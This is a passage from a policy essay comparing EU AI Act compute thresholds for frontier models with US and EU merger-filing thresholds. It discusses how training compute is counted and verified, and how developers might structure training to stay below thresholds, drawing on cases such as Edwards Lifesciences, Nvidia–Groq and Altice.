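Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of private training text, and keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 operations. The total is now 1.03 × 10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission. If it could leave out the discarded text, the total for the same finished model would be only 6.7 × 10^24.

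Other questions of this kind are still open. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to count compute twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a better design, then building a new model on that design with compute below the threshold. Lawmakers can answer all of these questions, as the Commission has begun to do. But American states might answer them differently from one another, and a model could then be covered in one state but not another, even if both set the same compute threshold.

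### Checking the developer's figure

The Commission relies on developers' own figures for all of this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies may not disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use.

An outsider could try to work backwards from the hardware. The Commission's guidelines give a second formula for this purpose:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average share of peak speed achieved

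The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would perform the 1.08 × 10^25 operations for the 120-billion-parameter model in about 25 days.

A cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm the first two numbers, and the manufacturer publishes the third. The fourth depends on how well the developer's software uses the chips. At 35% of peak speed instead of 50%, the same chips over the same 25 days would perform 7.6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. The cloud company might also not know whether its customer had trained one large model or several small ones, or had spent part of the time answering users' questions.

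Outside evidence can therefore show that a developer was able to cross the threshold, and it makes a very large hidden run hard to deny. The Commission would need the developer's own records to prove that a particular model crossed the threshold. It can demand them, but the EU AI Act does not require an independent check of the count before the developer submits it. Until someone checks the count, self-assessment is a weaker safeguard for AI developers than for merging companies, whose figures come from accounts that others have already examined.

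### How well compute tracks danger

Lawmakers had good reason to expect compute to track capability when they chose compute thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" behind this belief. Researchers found that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as compute and data increase, so a developer or regulator could roughly forecast how good a model would be from the resources used to train it.

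However, no particular number marks the point where models become dangerous. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters wanted a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to using a proxy in itself, because laws often do. The HSR Act's $133.9 million threshold has no special economic meaning either.

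They object that the proxy is getting worse. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The longer o1 spends on a question, the better it does on many tasks. This uses computing power at inference, when people run the finished model, and none of that power counts as training compute. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

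Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research that puts o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that this figure may be wrong. If it is right, and OpenAI trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and the revoked US order both set thresholds for training but did not address inference. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason for longer. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU threshold without its developer concealing or misreporting anything.

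Caputo also considers what happens if larger pre-training runs stop driving progress. In early 2025, several big runs had reportedly disappointed their developers, and some leading researchers expected good training text to run short. Caputo acknowledges that others disagreed. But the threshold loses accuracy even if pre-training keeps producing gains, since developers can add reasoning to a model of almost any size.

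This problem is more serious for smaller models than for the best ones. A company trying to build the most capable model has strong reasons to use both more training and more reasoning. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any compute threshold that lawmakers set today. A training threshold should therefore still cover the most capable models, but developers and regulators can no longer assume that a model below it is weak.

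One proposed repair is to include inference in the measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of logarithms, which can be written as:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b are equal, a hundred times more inference makes up for a hundred times less training, as in Ansari's illustration. The paper calls the measure imperfect. The right weights probably vary by task, since extra thinking time helps more with a proof than with recalling an obscure fact.

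Inference compute would also make a poor filing threshold. A developer can plan its training compute, but its customers decide how long to run the model after release. The law could use the longest reasoning time the developer offers, which would work for a model on the developer's own servers. But if the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model for as long as they can afford, so there is no maximum to report.

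Lawmakers could also try to test for dangerous capabilities directly, as the NSA's classified cyber test does. That comes closer to what governments care about, but a developer cannot run such a test on a model it has yet to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold doesn't create that incentive, because it applies regardless of what a developer finds.

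### Which way the threshold should move

The HSR thresholds change automatically every year because the Act ties them to gross national product, a measure of national income. They therefore tend to rise except in recessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). The minimum deal value was $126.4 million in 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) puts the latest increase at 5.93%. The new amounts took effect on 17 February 2026.

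Prosek and Chadd (2026), in *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds*, list the original thresholds before indexing: $50 million for the minimum deal size, $10 million and $100 million for the size of the companies, and $200 million for the deal size above which company size no longer matters. All four are now almost 2.7 times as high. Without indexing, growth and inflation would have brought ever smaller deals under the Act.

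It is harder to say which way an AI threshold should move. Chips get cheaper and developers spend more on them, so more models pass any fixed threshold each year, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which is a reason to lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this fall in required compute the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

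Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training runs grow fourfold every year while the compute needed for a given capability halves. A threshold of 10^25 initially matches both the frontier and the compute needed for some dangerous capability. After three years, the frontier is at 6.4 × 10^26, but a model can reach the dangerous capability with 1.25 × 10^24. A threshold that follows the frontier would be about 500 times higher than one that follows the compute needed for the dangerous capability.

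Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. This keeps filings manageable and suits a government that mainly wants to know about new capabilities. It is a poor fit for specific dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, because a model that could give such help in 2026 can still give it in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier and much cheaper to reproduce.

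The EU AI Act leans towards a threshold that tracks the frontier, since the Commission's guidelines confirm that the bar for "high-impact capabilities" moves as the most advanced models improve. On that reading, the Act's numerical threshold should have gone up too. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add other indicators to keep up with better algorithms or hardware.

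The European Commission has been slow to use its power to update the AI Act's compute threshold. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Bertuzzi presents this as a conflict between keeping the law up to date and keeping it predictable.

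An index like the one in the HSR Act avoids most of that conflict, because companies know the formula even when they don't know next year's number. The HSR index tracks national income, which government statisticians publish and no merging company can do much to change. No comparable official figure exists for the AI frontier. A law could set the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest known training run, but developers keep those numbers secret from one another, so a smaller developer could not apply the test unless the authority published the figure. The authority would also have to trust the largest developer's report of its own compute.

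### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by making the developer's size the main trigger. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper offers this figure only as an example. Ball later joined the White House science office.

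They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A new drug goes through a long approval process and changes little once it is on the market, so it makes sense to regulate the drug. A financial product can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, and American law often regulates the bank as a whole. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, overlook a saboteur on its staff or use a model internally in a risky way, and the compute used for any one model would be a poor guide to these dangers.

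The approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so if each new model triggers a filing, somebody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered developer could instead report on all its models at regular intervals, and again before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

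This trigger is much closer to merger law than training compute is, because it resembles the HSR test for company size and uses money, which companies already count. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. It would also spare small firms the paperwork. They accept that a developer might split its spending between several companies to stay below $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long experience of disregarding such arrangements. The HSR Act already counts everything under the ultimate parent together.

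This spending would be harder to count than total turnover, though. The sample text covers only work on broadly capable models that aims to match or surpass typical human reasoning. A company such as Google would have to separate that work from its other AI research, and its auditors do not normally check that split. Spending is still a better guide than revenue, which California and New York use alongside compute, because a well-funded laboratory could spend billions on a powerful model before selling anything.

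The more serious objection is that small developers may catch up. If methods improve and older capabilities become cheap, a company spending $50 million might build a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves, and reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules because new dangers would tend to appear there first. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for the risk from everyone else. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and doubt that strict controls on using or possessing models would work without close international cooperation.

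Merger thresholds also miss small companies that matter. This weakness is more serious for AI, because a small developer can cause harm on its own. A small merger target usually becomes a problem when a large company buys it, and the test takes the buyer's size into account.

The HSR Act combines deal size with company size, applying a company-size test to medium-sized deals but not to the largest ones. An AI law could similarly require developers that spend more than $1 billion a year to notify the authority of every training run above a fairly low compute threshold, and require other developers to report only much larger runs. With thresholds of 10^24 and 10^26, for example, a large developer would have to report the 70-billion-parameter model and a small one would not. The authority would learn about the small, efficient models that leading companies build, such as o1-mini, without making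 every start-up file. It would still need another way to find a model from a small developer that reached a dangerous capability with little compute.

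## Staying below the threshold by design

A company that knows the filing threshold can plan around it. It might agree to a lower price, split one purchase into several, or buy something other than shares and assets. US law allows this planning if the deal really is below the threshold and penalises it if the deal only looks that way on paper. The same distinction could apply to AI developers, who choose how long to train a model and how to divide the work.

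### Rule 801.90

A buyer and seller break no rule if they agree on $130 million for a business that might have sold for $140 million, purely to stay under the $133.9 million threshold. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that companies may price a deal just below the threshold even if their express purpose is to avoid filing, because the buyer has not bought more than the threshold amount. FTC staff take the same view of an investor who buys less than the threshold amount of shares on the open market.

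If a buyer pays $130 million for the business and another $10 million for a consulting contract that involves no consulting, the real price is $140 million. Under FTC Rule 801.90, which implements the HSR Act, any transaction or device used to avoid the filing duty "shall be disregarded", and the Act applies to the substance of the deal.

In an example from the rule's text, reproduced in LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, the owner of twenty hardware stores sells them to one buyer under five contracts of $12 million each, which close on five successive days. Each contract is well below the example's $50 million threshold, but the buyer pays $60 million in total. The companies must treat the five contracts as one sale and file.

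A violation requires both a purpose of avoiding the filing and a deal that is reportable in substance. To establish purpose, FTC staff ask whether the companies would have chosen the same structure without the requirement to file and wait. A sound business reason is not always a defence. In March 2016 Toshiba urgently needed money from the sale of its medical business to Canon, and a merger review would have taken too long. Toshiba sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon one non-voting share plus options for about $6 billion. Canon took control that December, after filing. FTC staff accepted that Toshiba may have had a legitimate wish to avoid bankruptcy, but Toshiba got the money early only by delaying the filing. A structure that saved tax for reasons unrelated to filing would have been acceptable. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle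 in 2019.

The agencies have used the rule only occasionally. In the late 1980s they pursued investors who had arranged for an investment bank to buy shares that the investors would take over later. Donald Trump agreed to pay $750,000 in 1988 to settle one of these cases, according to HSF Kramer.

A rule about purpose also makes the law less predictable. In 2003 the FTC's staff advised that a company could pay its owners a special dividend before a sale without breaking Rule 801.90, even if the payment shrank the company below the size test. They withdrew that advice in 2020 because some payouts might be made to avoid filing. The staff also decline to say in advance whether the rule applies to a particular deal, so companies have to decide for themselves, knowing that the agencies may later read their emails and disagree.

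### Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech

Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart devices, began negotiating in early 2024 to buy JC Medical from Genesis MedTech, a Singapore company. JC Medical was testing a replacement valve for aortic regurgitation, in which a heart valve leaks. Only one other company, JenaValve, had a comparable device in US trials. Edwards was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, without telling Genesis, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

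Edwards worried that a merger review would delay the JC Medical deal, so it wanted a price below the filing threshold, then $119.5 million. Genesis valued the business at $125 million to $150 million and would not accept a price that low. In April JC Medical proposed that Edwards pay $115 million plus later milestone payments, and also invest $10 million to $35 million in Genesis "to close the gap", in the complaint's words. JC Medical sent Edwards the terms for the purchase and the investment in the same email.

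Edwards signed and closed the purchase on 22 July 2024 without making a merger filing or announcing the deal. The next day it agreed to buy JenaValve for $945 million, and on 9 August it bought $25 million of non-voting shares in Genesis. JenaValve did not know when it signed that its only rival already belonged to Edwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026).

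The companies had valued the milestone payments at about $1.8 million, which made the declared price $116.8 million, or $2.7 million below the threshold. The purchase exceeded the threshold if about 11% of the $25 million investment was a disguised payment for JC Medical, so the government did not have to show that all of it was.

Edwards later told JenaValve that nobody had reviewed the JC Medical purchase because it was "below the threshold! Intentional". That remark is embarrassing but would not have been enough to support the case alone, since companies are allowed to aim below the threshold. The case depended on the evidence that both companies regarded the investment as part of the deal.

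The JenaValve purchase was far too large to avoid a filing. The FTC opened an in-depth investigation, which gave it access to Edwards' internal documents and led it to the JC Medical deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm. If Edwards had bought only JC Medical, the FTC might never have found out how the companies arrived at the price.

The FTC sued to block the JenaValve purchase and argued that the failure to file for JC Medical was an implied admission of antitrust risk. On 9 January 2026, after a six-day hearing, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The companies abandoned the deal soon afterwards.

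On 13 July, Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million to settle the case over the missing filing, which the FTC described as the largest penalty ever for failing to file. For five years Edwards must also give the FTC 30 days' notice before buying any stake in a company that sells this type of valve in the United States or is testing one there. This requirement applies at any price, so Edwards cannot avoid it by structuring a deal to fall below a threshold. If the FTC asks for more information, Edwards must wait another 30 days after answering.

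The settlement contains no admission, and a spokesperson for Edwards told MedTech Dive that the company had complied with the law. No court ruled on whether the investment was part of the price. The main terms do not require Edwards to sell JC Medical.

### Nvidia and Groq

The government alleged that Edwards disguised the price of a company it bought. In December 2025, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, openly agreed to pay $20 billion to Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running trained models. In return, Nvidia got a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and the right to hire Groq's chief executive, president and most of its engineers. The companies did not file, although the price was more than 150 times the filing threshold.

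The FTC office that runs the filing system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules. Hiring staff does not require a filing either. The filing threshold therefore did not apply, whatever the price.

HSF Kramer argues that such deals are legitimate. Groq kept operating and could license its technology to others. Unlike the investment banks in the 1980s, nobody held shares on the buyer's behalf, and unlike Canon and Toshiba, the companies had no plan to complete a takeover later. Engineers are also free to change employers. The firm thinks that a deal with real economic substance should not fall under Rule 801.90 without some sign of subterfuge, and that companies have no duty to choose a structure that requires a filing. Nvidia makes a similar argument, telling reporters that it "did not acquire Groq", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia's $20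 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*.

Two Democratic senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to Nvidia in March 2026 that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". They argued that the licence is non-exclusive in name only, because other companies have less reason to license a design when the people who would improve it work for Nvidia.

Nvidia's accounts give this argument some support. The company recorded $14.4 billion of the licence as goodwill, attributed mainly to the workforce and the technology's future development, and only $2.5 billion as the technology itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. Under US accounting rules, companies record goodwill when they acquire a business. Accounting and merger law define an acquisition differently, so this does not prove that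 Nvidia should have filed, but it fits poorly with the company's claim that it only bought a licence and hired some staff.

What happened to Groq afterwards matters more. HSF Kramer accepts that a licence can be exclusive in practice if the licensor dissolves after granting it. Groq did not dissolve, and in August 2026 it was raising $350 million for its cloud business. But Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that it had stopped designing chips. If nobody else can realistically develop the technology, the government could argue that Nvidia in effect acquired an asset. Unless the government can show this, proof that Nvidia wanted to avoid a review would not be enough.

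The Justice Department began investigating soon after the deal was announced and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. Sources told reporters in September 2026 that a fine was possible but that the department would probably not undo the deal (The Indian Express, *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had said in January that his agency was examining whether companies structure such deals to avoid review. By late November, US enforcers had taken no action against such a deal, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Two former Groq engineers have also sued its former board, but their complaint is about how the money was shared.

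By contrast, Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outright for almost $13 billion, less than the Groq deal. The Justice Department is already asking how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors, and the companies expect to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*.

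A broader definition of a merger would cover more of these deals. Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection, an AI start-up, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated this as a merger that it could review, and cleared it. The European Commission also examined the deal closely but made no decision because of limits on its jurisdiction. The drawback of the British approach is that a company hiring a large team has to consider whether it is acquiring a business, without a clear headcount threshold.

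### Minority stakes and computing contracts

A large company can also gain influence over an AI developer by investing in it and supplying its computing power. In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon as its main cloud provider.

Such a partnership has a legitimate purpose. Training a frontier model costs more than most start-ups can raise elsewhere, and a cloud company has both money and chips. Anthropic also remained a separate company and took investment from Google, one of Amazon's main rivals. Even so, a developer may hesitate to compete with an investor that also supplies its computing power, even if that investor has no formal control.

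UK merger law can cover this kind of relationship because it extends to "material influence" over a company as well as outright control. But in September 2024 the CMA found that it could not investigate the partnership, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million threshold then in force and the partnership did not meet an alternative test based on share of supply.

Anthropic's British sales really were small, so this was not avoidance, and a rule against avoidance would have changed nothing. To review such a partnership, the CMA would have needed a different threshold, perhaps one based on the size of the investment, or a power to review deals below the threshold.

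American law leaves a different gap because the HSR thresholds apply to voting shares and assets. An investor can put a large sum into non-voting shares without filing. A contract to buy computing power also falls outside the thresholds because it is an ordinary purchase of services. Adding up everything an investor pays or supplies to a developer would close part of this gap, but it would also bring many routine cloud contracts into merger control.

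### Training just under the line

The EU AI Act has no general anti-avoidance rule like Rule 801.90. It relies instead on the compute count and on the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold. How well this works depends on how a developer stays below 10^25 operations.

The 120-billion-parameter model from the last section uses 1.08 × 10^25 operations, so its developer has to notify the Commission. If the developer cuts the model to 110 billion parameters and keeps the same training text, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^24 and notification is no longer required. This is like agreeing on a genuinely lower price. An aggregation rule, which adds related pieces together before applying the threshold, would not change the result because there are no other pieces to add. A substance-over-form rule would not change it either, because the model really is below the threshold.

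Lawmakers can probably tolerate this. The smaller model uses 8% less compute, so it should be only slightly less capable. The developer also has to accept the same limit on every later model. If the smaller model is still dangerous, the Commission can designate it or lower the threshold.

The 30% margin for estimates gives developers more room to stay below the threshold. A developer could choose a method that gives 9.9 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25. Lawmakers could require developers within 30% of the threshold to submit their calculations, without imposing the heavier duties on those models. That would keep a clear numerical rule and make it riskier to choose a method for its low estimate.

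### Splitting a training run

A developer could also train the 120-billion-parameter model halfway, save its parameters and have a sister company finish the job. Each company would perform 5.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the AI threshold, just as each contract for the hardware stores was below the merger threshold.

The Commission's guidelines deal with this kind of split fairly well. They count the compute behind the saved parameters towards the finished model, and they treat later work by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The total is therefore 1.08 × 10^25, and the Commission does not have to prove why the companies split the work. The HSR Act has a similar rule for shares, which counts everything the buyer will hold after the deal, including what it bought earlier.

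An AI law should also count work across the whole corporate group, as the HSR Act does. Otherwise affiliates could argue about whether one was working on another's behalf. For unrelated companies, the law can follow the investment bank cases and treat one company as another's agent if it trains part of a model for the other under an agreement to hand it over.

Splitting is harder to judge when the pieces are never combined into one model. A developer might train separate models for coding, biology and conversation, using 6 × 10^24 operations for each, and offer them through a single chatbot that sends each question to the right one. Training all three takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, but each model counted separately is below the threshold.

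A rule that added up every model behind a product would cover the chatbot. It would also cover many harmless products that combine small models, and developers would have to recalculate whenever they added one. Under a substance-over-form rule, the authority would ask whether the developer would have separated the models if there had been no threshold. Often it would have, since small specialised models are cheaper to run. That saving resembles the tax saving that FTC staff would accept. The authority could usually distinguish saving money from avoiding the threshold only by reading internal documents, and a developer could not be sure before training how the authority would decide.

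### Building on someone else's model

A company can train another developer's published model further. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This spares the many businesses that make small adjustments to an existing model from a provider's obligations.

The fraction produces odd results for large models. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, a third of which is 1.2 × 10^25. Another company could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify it, more than the systemic-risk threshold, and still stay below the one-third limit. The original developer would have notified the Commission of its own model, but perhaps not of the modified version.

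There is also a gap just below the threshold. Suppose an original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company's modification adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is less than a third of the original. If the Commission applied only the one-third test, neither company would have to notify it, although a single developer doing the same work would. This can happen whenever the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations.

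The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model enough to matter. A firmer aggregation rule would make the modifying company notify whenever the combined total exceeded 10^25 and its own contribution was above a modest minimum, set to protect companies making minor changes. The main difficulty is that the company may not know how much compute the original took. In that case, the guidelines already replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model. Lawmakers could instead require anyone who publishes a large model to publish its training compute too.

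Copying another model's abilities by training on its outputs is harder to account for in any compute count. Including the larger model's training compute, which the guidelines leave out, would catch more capable small models, but it would also put a tiny model over the threshold just because a very large one generated its training text. A substance-over-form rule would seldom help, since developers have good commercial reasons to build models that are cheap to run.

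### Combining the two rules

The authority should rely mainly on aggregation because developers can apply it before they train, and the authority can check it without proving intent. It should reserve a substance-over-form rule for arrangements with little purpose except avoidance, such as a sister company that exists only to finish a training run. Like Rule 801.90, that rule should not apply to a model that is genuinely below the threshold.

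An AI authority could reduce the uncertainty by giving the advance rulings that FTC staff refuse to give. With so few developers near the threshold, it could answer their questions one by one. A developer that described its plan accurately could then rely on the answer.

Finding avoidance would still be difficult. The FTC discovered the JC Medical deal only because Edwards also made a purchase that it had to report. A large AI developer with one notified model could be caught in the same way if the authority is allowed to ask about its other models. But a developer that kept every model below the threshold on paper would never file, so the authority would have to depend on whistleblowers, chip suppliers and cloud companies for the first sign of avoidance.

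## The duty to wait and what counts as closing early

Companies that keep a deal below the filing threshold often want to avoid the wait more than the paperwork. Edwards feared a delay, and Toshiba needed its money at once. Under the duty to wait, which lawyers call the standstill obligation, companies may not carry out a notified deal until the authority clears it or the waiting period ends.

The most obvious breach is to complete the purchase during the review, as Illumina did when it bought Grail. But a buyer can also take control of a business before it owns the shares, by vetoing its contracts or instructing its managers. Courts have therefore had to decide how much a buyer may do before clearance. A waiting period for AI models would raise the same problem, and it would be harder to solve because a model has no closing date.

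### Two duties and two kinds of breach

Article 4(1) of the EU Merger Regulation requires companies to notify the European Commission of a large merger after signing the agreement and before implementing the merger. Article 7(1) separately forbids them to implement it until they have notified the Commission and received clearance. If the Commission makes no decision in time, the merger counts as cleared.

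The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (troisième chambre)* (2023), the final judgment in the Altice case, describes a breach of Article 4(1) as an instantaneous infringement and a breach of Article 7(1) as a continuous one. The first occurs when a company starts to implement a deal it hasn't notified, and the second lasts as long as the early implementation does.

Suppose a buyer takes control of a company on 1 March, notifies the Commission on 1 April and receives clearance on 1 June. The buyer breached Article 4(1) on 1 March, and the late filing does not cure that breach. It also breached Article 7(1) from 1 March until 1 June. If it had filed in February and taken control on 1 March, it would have breached only Article 7(1).

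The Commission also has different time limits for imposing fines, with three years for a missed notification and five for early implementation, according to Collins (2023), in *Altice Group Lux v Commission*. Collins was the Advocate General in the case, a member of the Court who gives it independent advice before it rules.

Under Article 7(3), the Commission can lift the standstill on request, before or after the companies file. It has to weigh how waiting would affect the companies and others against the threat the merger poses to competition, and it can attach conditions. A buyer might ask to close early if the target would run out of money before the review ended.

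### How Altice took charge of PT Portugal

Altice, a telecommunications group based in the Netherlands, wanted to buy the Portuguese operator PT Portugal from Oi, a Brazilian company. Altice already owned two smaller operators in Portugal, Cabovisão and ONI, so a competition review was certain.

Altice appeared to do much of what a careful buyer should. It told the Commission about its plan on 31 October 2014, signed the purchase agreement on 9 December, and sent a draft notification with a copy of the agreement in early February. It filed formally on 25 February 2015. The Commission cleared the deal on 20 April on condition that Altice sell Cabovisão and ONI. Altice announced on 2 June that the shares had changed hands.

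The trouble was that the purchase agreement required Oi, until closing, to get Altice's written consent before PT Portugal could enter, end or change a wide range of contracts. It also gave Altice a say over PT Portugal's pricing and management structure. *Gun-jumping in M&A*, by the law firm White & Case, adds that the financial thresholds for consent were low enough to cover many contracts.

Buyers have a good reason to want some rights of this kind, because a seller that has already agreed on a price might neglect the business or sign contracts that the buyer will have to honour. The law therefore tolerates clauses that protect the target's value between signing and closing. Altice's clauses went further, and Altice offered no evidence that PT Portugal's business was at risk without them.

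Altice replied that it had no real veto, because Oi's decisions would have been valid even if Oi had ignored the clause, leaving Altice only a claim for compensation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a contractual duty to ask for consent, backed by a penalty for not asking, was enough to give Altice decisive influence. The ruling is surely right in practice, because a seller facing a claim for damages will normally ask.

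The Commission also found that Altice had used its influence to intervene in PT Portugal's business on seven occasions, including one where it gave instructions for a marketing campaign. Altice also received confidential information about PT Portugal's performance and future prices. Merging companies can lawfully share some sensitive data through a "clean team", a small group that keeps the information away from the people who set prices, but Collins notes that Altice had no such safeguards.

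The Commission treated the exchanges of information as further evidence that Altice was behaving like an owner, though they were not a breach in themselves. Altice wanted the Commission to judge them under the ordinary ban on anticompetitive agreements, but the Court held that they belonged in the merger case because they had helped Altice take control early.

The Commission learned from the press that executives of the two companies had met, and asked Altice about it a week before clearing the deal. It opened a formal investigation in March 2016. Altice could not easily plead ignorance, since its own documents showed that advisers had warned it about gun-jumping. On 24 April 2018, the Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for failing to notify before implementing the deal and another €62.25 million for implementing it before clearance.

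Altice argued that there would have been nothing to unwind if the Commission had prohibited the merger, because the shares had stayed with Oi throughout the review. This argument matters a good deal for AI, but the Court did not accept that a deal is implemented only when there is something to dissolve. It also held that a temporary step can contribute to a lasting change of control, since only the change has to last. Altice had relied on the contract for 4 months and 11 days before clearance, after which it owned the company.

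### Whether two fines punish one act

Altice said that the Commission had punished it twice for the same conduct. Article 7(1) prohibits implementing a deal before notifying it, so every breach of Article 4(1) also breaches Article 7(1). Altice argued that both articles protected the same interest, effective advance review of mergers, and that the wider offence should absorb the narrower one.

Under the previous regulation, from 1989, companies had to notify a deal within a week of signing. The maximum fine was 50,000 ecus (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for failing to do so, and 10% of turnover for implementing a deal early. The 2004 regulation dropped the one-week deadline and set the maximum at 10% of turnover for both offences. Altice argued that this had turned a minor procedural rule into a second ban on closing early.

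The EU's General Court rejected these arguments in 2021, and the Court of Justice did the same in November 2023. One article requires a company to notify a merger, and the other forbids it from implementing the merger too early. Slaughter and May's *Altice loses appeal against European Commission gun-jumping fine* reports the finding that the two provisions pursue "autonomous" objectives. A company that notifies and then acts too early breaks only the second duty. If the Commission could fine only early implementation, it could not impose a specific penalty for failing to notify.

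The Court added that the two fines together must be proportionate. Altice had suggested a simpler way to achieve that: a single fine, set higher if the company had also failed to notify. That could work. The Court replied that separate fines are necessary for effective review, but this does not quite explain why a single fine couldn't work. White & Case accept that separate fines are technically understandable but say the result seems "a bit like double jeopardy".

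The complaint has some force in Altice's case. The purchase agreement gave Altice influence from the day of signing, so it breached the duty to notify that day, although the Commission already knew about the planned deal. Altice filed 78 days later. The General Court cut the fine for failing to notify by 10% because Altice had approached the Commission early. The Court of Justice reduced it further, to €52.9 million, because the Commission had not explained why it fined a momentary breach as much as a continuing one.

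Separate offences for failing to file and closing early make more sense when a company hides its deal altogether, and hiding is the main worry with AI. Suppose a law made developers wait but penalised only early deployment. A developer that planned to deploy early would do better not to file, since filing would alert the authority and not filing wouldn't increase the fine. Conversely, the EU AI Act penalises a missing notification but lets a developer that notifies on time deploy without waiting.

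### Ernst & Young and the limits of the duty

If every step towards a merger counted as implementing it, companies could not prepare for one. A Danish case established which steps count. In November 2013, KPMG's Danish firm agreed to merge with the rival accounting firm Ernst & Young. On the day they announced the deal, KPMG Denmark gave notice that it would leave the international KPMG network.

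KPMG Denmark's notice that it would leave the KPMG network was irreversible, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018), and it affected the market before the review was over. Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ provides guidance on gun jumping in Danish EY KPMG merger* describes how KPMG International announced that it would stay in Denmark and several clients decided to move to it. The Danish competition authority treated the notice as gun-jumping, even though KPMG Denmark left the network only after clearance. Ernst & Young challenged the decision, and a Danish court asked the Court of Justice how far the standstill obligation extends.

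The Court ruled in May 2018, in case C-633/16, that the obligation prohibits "any transaction which contributes to lasting change of control", as quoted in a paper published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. KPMG Denmark's termination notice did not meet that test, because it gave Ernst & Young no power over the Danish firm and the two remained competitors until the merger. The law firm CMS quotes the Court as saying that this holds "irrespective of whether that termination has produced market effects".

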